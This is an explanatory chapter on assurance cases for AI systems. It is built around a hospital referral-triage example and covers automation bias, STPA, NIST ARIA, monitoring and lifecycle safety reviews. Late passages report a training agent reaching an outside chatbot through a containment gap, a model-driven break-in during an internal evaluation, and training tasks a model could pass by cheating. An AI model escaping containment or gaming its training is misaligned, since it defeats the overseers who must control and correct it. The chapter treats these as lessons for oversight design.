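A purchase contract can give the hospital the supplier's test records, but the hospital has to gather evidence about its own staff. In the illustrative figures, the tool misses about 36 urgent letters a year when scanned letters are included. How many of those patients wait longer depends on the nurse who reads the unflagged letters.

| Missed letters the nurse finds in time | Delays a year from missed letters | System claim of at most 10 delays |
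|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 × 0.20, or about 7 | Holds |
| 50% | 36 × 0.50, or 18 | Fails |

The claim holds at 80% even after the hospital adds as many as two delays from unread flags and breakdowns. The model is the same in both rows. The nurse's catch rate could fall from 80% to 50% just because the nurse has come to trust the tool's "not flagged" label. If the hospital went back to typed letters only, the same drop could make the system claim false while the model claim stayed true.

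To keep the total within 10, the nurse must find at least 78% of the 36 letters. In the earlier trial the nurse found 85 of 100, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 78%, so the hospital has little room for error. If the nurse read those letters without the tool's label, the trial leaves no margin for any effect the label may have.

The check can weaken for reasons other than trust in the label. The tool leaves about 36,500 letters a year unflagged, or 146 each working day, and only about one in 1,000 is urgent. A nurse with an hour for the task has 25 seconds per letter and may go a week or more without finding an urgent one. Staff may also work around the tool. Clerks tired of its false flags might open flagged letters in one batch at the end of the day, which would delay the patients it had correctly identified. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* adds that staff who don't feel safe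 disagreeing with an AI system cannot oversee it properly.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, gave AI developers a way to organise evidence of this kind. They borrowed from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how parts and people interact instead of adding up the failures of separate parts. Their framework has three layers:

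- *Capability* covers what the AI system and its technical components do, such as how often a chatbot states something false.
- *Human interaction* covers what happens to people who use the system, such as whether they believe the false statement.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment, such as a loss of trust in news media.

At the hospital, the tool's miss rate belongs to the capability layer and the nurse's catch rate to the human interaction layer. Family doctors might also learn which words trigger a flag and start using them in every letter, which would be a systemic effect. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once and use findings from one to decide what to look for in another.

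Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few examined people using the systems or the systems' wider effects. The evaluations left gaps even for well-covered harms. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% dealt with bias about gender and occupation, while the discrimination benchmarks neglected traits such as age, disability and religion.

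Researchers have since run more experiments with users, and NIST has built a testing programme that combines model tests with human use. The framework's main limitation is that it identifies where evaluators should look but not how a particular organisation might go wrong, so they need a separate method for that.

### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, which the hospital could follow like this:

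1. *Define the purpose.* The loss to prevent is harm to a patient who waits too long. The hazard is an urgent letter sitting in the routine queue. The system includes the tool, the clerks, the nurse, the consultants and the manager who sets their hours.
2. *Model the control structure.* The analysts draw who controls what, and what each controller learns in return. The manager controls how long the nurse has, and gets a monthly count of the urgent letters the nurse found.
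3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* They take each action in the diagram and ask how it could lead to the hazard.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They work out why someone might take the unsafe action.
5. *Derive safety requirements.* They write rules that would prevent it.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists ways a control action can become unsafe. The table applies them to the nurse's check of unflagged letters.

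| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody checks the letters while the nurse is on holiday |
| Incorrect | The nurse reads an urgent letter and leaves it in the routine queue |
| Mistimed | The nurse checks Friday's letters on Tuesday |
| Out of sequence | Clerks book routine appointments before the nurse has read the letters |
| Too long | The check runs on until the day's urgent appointments have gone |
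| Stopped too soon | The nurse's hour ends with 30 letters unread |

Suppose the analysts ask why the check might stop too soon. The manager's monthly report counts only the urgent letters the nurse finds, not those the nurse misses. The count is only two or three, so the manager concludes that the check is hardly needed and shortens it. The nurse then finds even fewer, which seems to confirm the decision. Everyone has acted reasonably and the software has worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how, in AI systems generally, a loss can likewise occur even when every component works properly.

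The hospital could require a second reader to take any letters left at the end of the hour, and forbid the manager from shortening the check without evidence of how many urgent letters it misses. The analysts would then repeat the process, because a new control can create new hazards. For example, the nurse might read less carefully, knowing that someone else will read the rest.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to frontier models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight always match the model's actual capabilities. If those capabilities exceed the safeguards and oversight, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

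STPA takes a lot of expert time, and engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake. It also looks for the worst case without estimating how likely it is. The hospital would learn that the nurse might trust the label too much, but it would still have to measure how much difference the label makes.

### Model scores and the results people get

Controlled studies provide such measurements. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people and models on the same 396 mathematics, physics and moral judgement questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers had to try each of the nine questions themselves before consulting the chatbot, and others could consult it immediately. Everyone earned a small bonus for each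 correct answer.

The researchers also gave the questions to the models alone, 50 times each. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using them. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer in their own words, so part of the usual gap comes from an artificial test format.

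The gap between models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone and gave free-form answers. The gap was only 9 points among people who could consult the chatbot immediately, and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out information that the benchmark had given the model, which held back the stronger model. They also caught some mistakes, which helped the weaker model more because it made more of them. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would therefore have overestimated the better model's advantage for its staff.

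Even a formula that combined the model's accuracy on each question with that of people working alone predicted the accuracy of people using the model only moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 in the two conditions.

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues found a larger gap. Models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in under 34.5%. The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the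 real participants.

The conversations suggest that the failures also happened because people could barely tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions in each conversation, of which 34% were correct. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct. Exam questions don't test this ability, because nobody has to choose between the model's suggestions.

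Both studies used models from 2024 and tasks that the researchers supplied, so their numbers are a poor guide to current products. The studies are still strong evidence that evaluators need to measure people's results directly. Simulated users may eventually reduce the cost. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, its correlation with real results on other questions rose by more than 20 points. But they could measure this improvement only because they already had real results for comparison.

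Asking users what they think is no substitute either. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of their work depended on the model's real capability, but changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt, not on how well they had done the task. The hospital's staff could therefore rate a tool highly even though it causes 18 delays a year.

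### What people do when the tool is wrong

The nurse's check matters only when the tool has made a mistake, so the hospital needs evidence about those cases. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

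People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free advice. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably larger. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

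Better design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the uncertainty range ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked. The traffic-light signal could also do harm if the three other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

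*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that explaining an AI recommendation to people does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice. People also defer more to AI when its output is hard to check.

Human checks can still work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists working with the model identified most of them, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. Those doctors were reviewing detailed assessments in their own field, whereas the hospital's nurse has 25 seconds for each letter. Catch rates vary so much with the task, the time and the people that the hospital cannot use a rate measured in another study.

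### A study of the hospital's own staff

The hospital could measure its own catch rate as follows:

1. Define the outcome as the share of missed urgent letters that the reader finds in time, and also count the routine letters moved up by mistake.
2. Recruit everyone who will do the check, including the people who cover holidays.
3. Collect urgent letters that the tool really missed, as in the earlier trial, and mix them with ordinary letters.
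4. Assign the letters at random to two conditions, one in which the reader sees the label "not flagged" and one without labels.
5. Give readers the workload and time they will have in practice, which here means 146 letters in an hour.
6. Put the catch rate for labelled letters into the calculation of delays.

Suppose readers found 40 of 50 missed letters without the label and 25 of 50 with it. The difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 48, so the hospital could be confident that the label was causing readers to find fewer of these letters. The hospital might then show the nurse all the letters in one list without labels, or give the nurse more time, and run the study again. The assurance case should use the catch rate with the label, because that is how the nurse will work.

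Readers would still find the study easier than their normal work. At the real rate of one urgent letter in 1,000, the hospital would need about 50,000 letters to include 50 missed ones, so it has to use a higher proportion of urgent letters. Readers who keep finding urgent letters are likely to stay more alert than they would at work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out a similar weakness in research on AI-assisted diagnosis, where most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

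### Field trials and NIST's ARIA programme

A *field trial* studies people using a system in or close to its real setting. The hospital could run its planned pilot in half the clinics for three months, but the tool would miss only four or five urgent letters in that time. On average, about one of these would be delayed if the nurse found 80% of them, and about two if the nurse found 50%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

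The hospital can learn more by putting 50 old letters that the tool missed into the pilot's queue, with marks that only the researchers can see. The nurse should know that test letters will appear, but not when. A second clinician should reread every unflagged letter the next day, so that if the nurse misses a real patient, the delay is short. Someone should also watch and interview staff to learn what the figures don't show, such as why the clerks started opening flagged letters in batches.

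NIST has tried to turn such work into a general method. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests the same application at three levels. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people use it. NIST reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

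The three tasks stood in for more serious risks. Applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, to represent protecting confidential information. They also had to plan meals that met dietary needs, to represent risks from personalisation, and plan trips without inventing facts. Field testers chatted with an application until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators judged the conversations separately. NIST (2025) published scores for three examples, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk of invalid or unreliable results.

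| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Model testing gave the lowest risk score of the three levels for applications A and B, and the highest for C. Someone who ran only the model tests could therefore have been too confident about A and B and too worried about C. However, the evidence is thin because the model tests used only three to eight prompts for each task, and one of the meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". NIST was also still developing ways to include uncertainty in the scores, and warns against comparing the applications with one another.

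Field testers and annotators also disagreed. For C, the testers' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators' labels for the same level gave 3.56. For B, the testers saw more risk than the annotators. Averaging the two scores hides these disagreements, so readers need to see the results separately.

NIST combines its results in a *measurement tree* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). Individual results sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below by a stated rule. The rule determines which differences the summary shows. For example, results of 1 and 3 have the same average as results of 2 and 2, but a higher maximum. At the hospital, an average across clinics would hide a clinic where the nurse's check had stopped working, whereas a maximum would reveal it. Greenberg and colleagues think that, until methods for handling uncertainty improve,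 the trees are better suited to describing a system than to ranking several.

ARIA's field tests also asked people to imagine a task involving a meal or a trip, and then to say how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The tests did not track what people did afterwards. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so an assurance case should not cite a good ARIA score as proof that a product is safe to use.

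In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations. A month earlier it had released a draft of a broader framework, called TEVV-Athlon after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit an organisation's own aims.

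### Fairness, explanation and contestability as claims

People affected by an AI system may care about more than its errors, such as whether it treats them fairly, how it was used, and whether they can *contest* a decision, meaning challenge it and have somebody reconsider. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published guidance on using assurance cases for such aims. Its *Argument-based assurance cases* describes starting with a broad goal, such as fairness, and identifying the properties the system needs to achieve it in its setting. Each property becomes a claim, supported by an argument about what the developers did and by records showing that they did it.

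One of the ICO's examples is the claim that a system's *target variable*, the thing it learns to predict, does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. The hospital's target is the consultants' label "urgent". If consultants tend to label very short letters as routine because these give little detail, the tool will disadvantage patients whose practices write them. The hospital should therefore compare the labels with later diagnoses separately for each practice.

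The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform supports the same approach with open-source software. A team states an ethical goal, breaks it down into claims about the system or the project, and links each claim to evidence. The software makes the team's reasoning easier to share, but people still have to judge the quality of that reasoning.

The hospital might write three claims of this kind:

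| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Urgent referrals from practices that write short letters are delayed no more often than other urgent referrals | Delay records by practice, and a check of the labels against later diagnoses |
| Explanation | At least nine in ten patients who read the hospital's notice can say what the tool does and who checks it | A test of the notice with patients, including some with limited English |
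| Contestability | If a patient or family doctor questions a letter's priority, a clinician who has not seen the tool's output rereads it within one working day | Records of challenges, and trial challenges about letters that the hospital knows were wrongly sorted |

The trial challenges matter because a hospital could answer every complaint within a day without ever changing a decision. Similarly, an accurate notice does not work as an explanation if patients cannot understand it.

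STPA can help analysts find how these claims might fail. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for assuring AI ethics, lets them count a loss of fairness as a loss to prevent, alongside losses of assets or reputation. At the hospital, they might notice that confident patients are more likely to telephone and ask for a second reading. The right to contest a decision would then move those patients ahead of others who were just as ill. The hospital could reduce the unfairness by rereading a random sample of letters that nobody has questioned, but this would take more clinical time. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* recommends that safety case authors set out such trade-offs so that the people affected, or their representatives, can understand and accept them.

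### Giving affected people a say

Patients can contribute most if the hospital involves them before it chooses its claims. It could ask a group of patients, carers, family doctors and clerks which outcomes they would find unacceptable, then draft claims and thresholds for them to dispute. Suppose the hospital stops counting a delay once a consultant has read the letter. A patient who needs an interpreter might object that she once missed an appointment because she could not understand the phone call. The hospital could then make a change that no test of the tool would have suggested, and count the time until each patient has received an appointment offer in a language they understand.

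The group also needs a way to challenge the results. The ICO suggests giving affected people a short summary in plain language, backed by a fuller version for experts and auditors. Confidential evidence can stay in a store that only authorised reviewers can open, and the hospital could pay for an independent statistician to examine it and answer the group's questions. The hospital should record each objection as a possible defeater, along with the reply. If an objection remains unresolved, the person who approves the tool should have to accept it explicitly as part of the residual risk, so that the hospital cannot consult people and then ignore what they say.

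Disagreement about fairness and similar matters doesn't rule them out of an assurance case, though some engineers would object that they are too subjective. People also disagree about safety thresholds. For example, no experiment could show that 10 delayed referrals a year are acceptable and 11 are not. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation is never neutral, because someone has to decide what to measure and which results count as good.

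An assurance case can separate the choice of a fairness standard from the measurement of whether it is met. Whether delays should be equally common across practices is a value judgement, and the case should record who made it and why. A critic who rejects the hospital's idea of fairness can still check the figures to see whether delays are equally common.

The objection is stronger when the measurement depends on judgement. In NIST's pilot, annotators had to decide whether an application had broken its rules by revealing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Before calibration, they could not tell in 111 of 741 judgements, or 15%. Evaluators can train annotators, have several of them assess each item and publish how often they disagree. If the disagreement remains large, the claim is too vague and needs to be narrower.

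Some claims may never become precise enough to test. If patients cannot agree on what it would mean for the tool to respect their dignity, the hospital should not claim that the tool does so. The hospital could still claim that patients were able to raise concerns about dignity and that it answered each one, using the record of concerns and replies as evidence.

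## Keeping the case valid from training to retirement

The hospital's top claim covers twelve months, but nearly all the evidence for it was gathered before those months begin. If staff stop updating the case once the hospital approves the tool, it may soon describe a system no longer in use. To keep the case valid, somebody has to know at each stage which claims currently apply, what new evidence could overturn them and who has the authority to stop the work. The table follows the referral tool through six stages. "Internal use" is the pilot, in which clerks still read every letter.

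| Stage | Live claims | New evidence | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The list of hazards is complete, and 10 delays a year is acceptable | The hazard workshop and records of present delays | The hospital's medical director |
| Training | The supplier's choices of data and settings reduce missed letters | The supplier's development records | The supplier's head of safety |
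| Internal use | The tool and the nurse stay within their limits | The test, the nurse's trial and the pilot | The clinician running the pilot |
| Release | The tool delays at most 10 urgent referrals a year | All the earlier results, assembled in one case | The medical director, who accepts the residual risk |
| Updates | Every claim that the change could make false | Retests and monthly counts | The clinician in charge of the service |
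| Retirement | No letter gets lost, and staff can still sort letters themselves | A comparison of the old and new queues, and a rehearsal | The medical director |

Some remedies are available only in the early stages. If the planning workshop suggests that the tool will perform poorly on scanned letters, the supplier can train it on more of them. If the hospital discovers the problem after buying the tool, its quickest remedy is to exclude scanned letters.

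Whoever sees the evidence first should be able to stop the tool. The clinician running the pilot should be able to switch it off without calling a meeting, although switching it back on could require the medical director's agreement.

### Whether frontier safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier models justify a release after the fact and neglect hazard analysis and design. They want developers to list hazards first, eliminate those they can, and make the rest less likely or less severe. Someone then accepts the remaining risk, and the safety case records these decisions. They warn that without this work, a case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

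They illustrate the approach with a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The model gets this ability partly from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant passage. Developers therefore train the model to refuse, and add further safety training because the first kind is imperfect. The person responsible might also have to accept a side effect, such as the model becoming more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A case that started at release could include how often the model refused, but would omit the earlier choices about data and training. The example is only a sketch, supported by published research rather than records from a real model.

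The complaint about timing fits the early papers well. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and say only that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life, as their critics acknowledge. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes monitoring after release, but its argument begins with a finished model.

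The complaint about hazard analysis is less convincing. Goemans and colleagues specify an attacker, a method and a target for each risk they consider, and Feakins and colleagues themselves compare such "threat models" to the hazardous events of safety engineering. But these analyses seldom change how the developer builds the model, and some cover only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues, for example, set their threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its effects grow that large. It should count as one earlier, because minor incidents can reveal a flaw while it is still easy to fix.

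Feakins and colleagues also object to AISI researchers' proposal for a separate pretraining safety case, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Separate cases can still work if each one states what later cases may rely on, much as component makers supply conditions of use.

Company policies partly answer the critique. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared include tests during training and after deployment, and conditions for halting development. A test during training can lead a developer to stop a dangerous run, but it doesn't explain why the developer chose the data or design.

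The best support for the critique comes from events at OpenAI. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk process to externally released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later happened during an internal evaluation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it.

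### Permission to continue training

OpenAI then began to wait for evidence before it started training, instead of training until somebody found a problem. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

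In September OpenAI went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, the process works like this:

1. The training team writes the case, covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
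3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected runs pause automatically.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

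Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

Individual vetoes are a good safeguard against group pressure because one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. But a research head who uses the veto delays their own department's work, so the safeguard may depend heavily on the head of safety.

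The dissenting report works only if its author can be blunt without fear of retaliation. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's position that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The letter gives one side of a dispute and does not show that any dissenting report was weaker as a result. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often these reports lead to a changed plan or a veto, since reports that never do are probably a formality.

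An incident on 20 September shows why the wording of a pause rule matters. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its containment. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for another two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would not have helped, because it applies to alerts that nobody acknowledges, and someone had responded quickly. A safer rule would pause the run automatically at the deadline unless someone had shown that the alert was false. By November, OpenAI's systems automatically stopped a job if monitors detected that a model had reached the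 internet.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The live claims change at each step, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

- During research, the main claims are that the model cannot get out of its closed environment and that monitors will notice if it tries. OpenAI does not yet consider a model's training reliable enough to prevent harm by itself.
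- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The containment claim no longer applies, so the case depends more on how the model behaves and whether monitors can follow what it does. Part of the new evidence comes from replaying records of earlier coding sessions.
- In external deployment, some users will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI adds more safety tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Reviewers also go back through alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

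If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership could reject the group's recommendations. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes similar arrangements at Anthropic, which escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, which sent its response plans to internal councils.

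These reviews address much of the York complaint about timing. They have less influence on design, because developers use most of them to decide whether to proceed with a model that already exists. One exception is the September guidelines' requirement that staff find and fix training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A developer that does this removes a cause of bad behaviour instead of testing for the behaviour later.

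OpenAI can also change its own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, resigned and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A nuclear operator's licence requires an adequate safety case, and the operator cannot waive that requirement when a project falls behind schedule.

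### Which changes reopen which claims

*Change control* is the procedure for deciding what to recheck when something changes. The warrants in an assurance case make this easier, because a change reopens every step whose warrant it could make false. The hospital might prepare a list like this:

| Change | Claims to reopen | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The tool's miss rate and the nurse's catch rate | Rerun the 1,000 labelled letters, then repeat the nurse's trial with letters the new version misses |
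| A new prompt | The same claims, and the limit on unread flags | Rerun the letters and count the false flags |
| Access to a new software tool, such as the booking system | The list of hazards, and the claim that the tool cannot reach other systems | Hold a new workshop and inspect the permissions |
| New readers, or less time to read | The nurse's catch rate | Repeat the trial under the new conditions |
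| Letters from a new area | The tool's miss rate | Test a fresh sample |
| A law or clinical guideline that redefines "urgent" | Every claim that uses the consultants' labels | Relabel the letters and recalculate |

The claim about the nurse needs to be checked again when the model changes, because the new model may miss different letters. Suppose a supplier truthfully advertises an update as an improvement because it lowers the tool's miss rate from 2% to 1.5%, but the letters it still misses are harder to catch, and the nurse's catch rate falls from 75% to 60%. The tool would miss 24 letters a year instead of 32, but the delays from missed letters would rise from 8 to 9.6 a year. With the two delays that the case allows for unread flags and breakdowns, the total could reach 11.6, above the limit of 10. These figures, like all the hospital's, are illustrative.

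Small changes can add up. If five prompt changes each raised the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate could go from 1.2% to 2.2% without any single change looking serious. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

### Updates without notice

The hospital's top-level claim expires when the supplier changes the model. If the supplier does this without telling the hospital, the hospital will be using a tool without a valid assurance case.

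The contract should require notice of every change and let the hospital stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The hospital also needs its own way to detect updates. Each morning it could run the same 200 old letters through the tool and compare the results with a stored copy. If the tool normally gives the same answer to the same letter, any difference means something has changed. An update that altered the result for 1% of such letters would have an 87% chance of changing at least one of the 200. If the tool's answers normally vary from day to day, the hospital first has to measure that variation and then look for larger differences.

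When the check finds a change, staff should return to the old procedure and ask the supplier what happened. They should also reread the letters the tool has left unflagged since the last clean check, about 146 if the check is daily or 730 if it is weekly. The tool can go back into service once the new version has passed the tests in the table above. If the supplier can't explain the change, the hospital should treat the product as a new system.

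### Indicators tied to claims

Some changes happen gradually, with no clear date. Family doctors may change how they write, or the nurse may become less careful. To detect such changes, the hospital can attach an *indicator* to each claim, which is a measurement that triggers a review when it crosses a set limit. For the claim about unread flags, the indicator might be the share of flagged letters still unopened after four hours.

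Lee and colleagues describe *dynamic safety cases*, which extend this approach by linking claims to live data, so software can mark a claim as doubtful as soon as its indicator crosses the limit. They also propose a registry that keeps each verified version of a case. If a patient was harmed in March, investigators could see what the hospital was claiming at the time and on what evidence.

Software can update a number in the assurance case, but a person has to decide whether it still measures the same thing. For example, recorded misses could fall because the tool has improved or because a nurse has stopped finding them.

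The records behind an indicator also have to contain the right details. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 cases in which investigators might need to know who made a decision, on what authority and for what reason. A check that looked only for an activity trace overstated what the records could establish in 75% of cases, and a check for a ledger did so in 50%. Because the cases are synthetic, these percentages do not describe real logs, but the mistake is easy to make. The hospital's log should show the model version, the result for each letter, who read the letter and when.

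### A monitoring rule for the referral tool

The hospital receives about 133 urgent letters a month. Suppose it learns of every miss immediately and sets an alarm to sound if the tool misses 7 or more of these letters. The table shows how often the alarm would sound if misses happened independently.

| True miss rate | Average misses a month | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance within three months |
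|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.6 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 2.7 | 2% | 6% |
| 4% | 5.3 | 29% | 64% |
| 10% | 13.3 | 98% | Almost certain |

The alarm works well for a sudden breakdown, but it would catch a doubling of the miss rate from 2% to 4% in only about 29% of months. Lowering the alarm limit to 6 misses would raise the monthly chance of catching the doubling to about 45%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm from 2% to about 5% when the true rate is 2%.

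Adding several months together works better. At a true rate of 2%, an alarm set at 13 misses in three months would sound falsely in about 6% of quarters, the same as the monthly alarm. It would catch a doubling of the rate in about 81% of quarters, compared with 64% for the monthly alarm. The hospital could keep the monthly alarm for sudden failures and add the quarterly one for slower failures, though using both would cause a few more false alarms.

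These figures also show a mistake in the hospital's case. Under Claim 1.4, the hospital will notice within a month if the tool changes enough to threaten its limits, but a doubling would threaten them and the monthly count will probably miss it. The hospital could change the claim to "usually within three months" and work out how many extra delays that would allow. If the nurse still found 75% of the missed letters, a doubling would cause about four delays over those three months instead of two. Somebody would have to accept the two extra delays as part of the residual risk, or pay for a better check.

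### Misses that come to light late

The nurse finds about three-quarters of the misses on the same day. The hospital may learn of the rest only when the patient attends a routine appointment months later or becomes seriously ill, and it may never learn of a few.

The prompt count is therefore too low. At a true miss rate of 4%, the nurse would find about four missed letters a month, and an alarm set at 7 would sound in only 11% of months. Setting the alarm at 6 would raise this to 21%, and false alarms would still be rare on these smaller counts.

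A decline in the nurse's checking can also hide a decline in the tool. Suppose the tool's miss rate doubled to 4% while the nurse's catch rate fell from 75% to 50%. The number of misses the nurse caught each month would rise only from 2.0 to 2.7, which looks like chance, while delays would quadruple from 0.7 to 2.7 a month.

The hospital should therefore monitor the tool and the nurse separately. The daily check on old letters detects changes in the tool, and test letters hidden in the queue measure how many misses the nurse finds. Neither detects a change in what family doctors write, so consultants should also label a fresh sample of letters every few months. When staff discover a miss late, they should record it under the month the letter arrived, so that the hospital knows when the problem began, even though January's misses might not trigger an alarm until May.

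The same delay affects retirement. Before the hospital switches the tool off, it has to make sure that no letter is left in a queue nobody will read, and that clerks who have relied on the flags can still sort letters without them. It should keep its logs and continue recording misses for months afterwards, since some patients with wrongly sorted letters will still be waiting for appointments.

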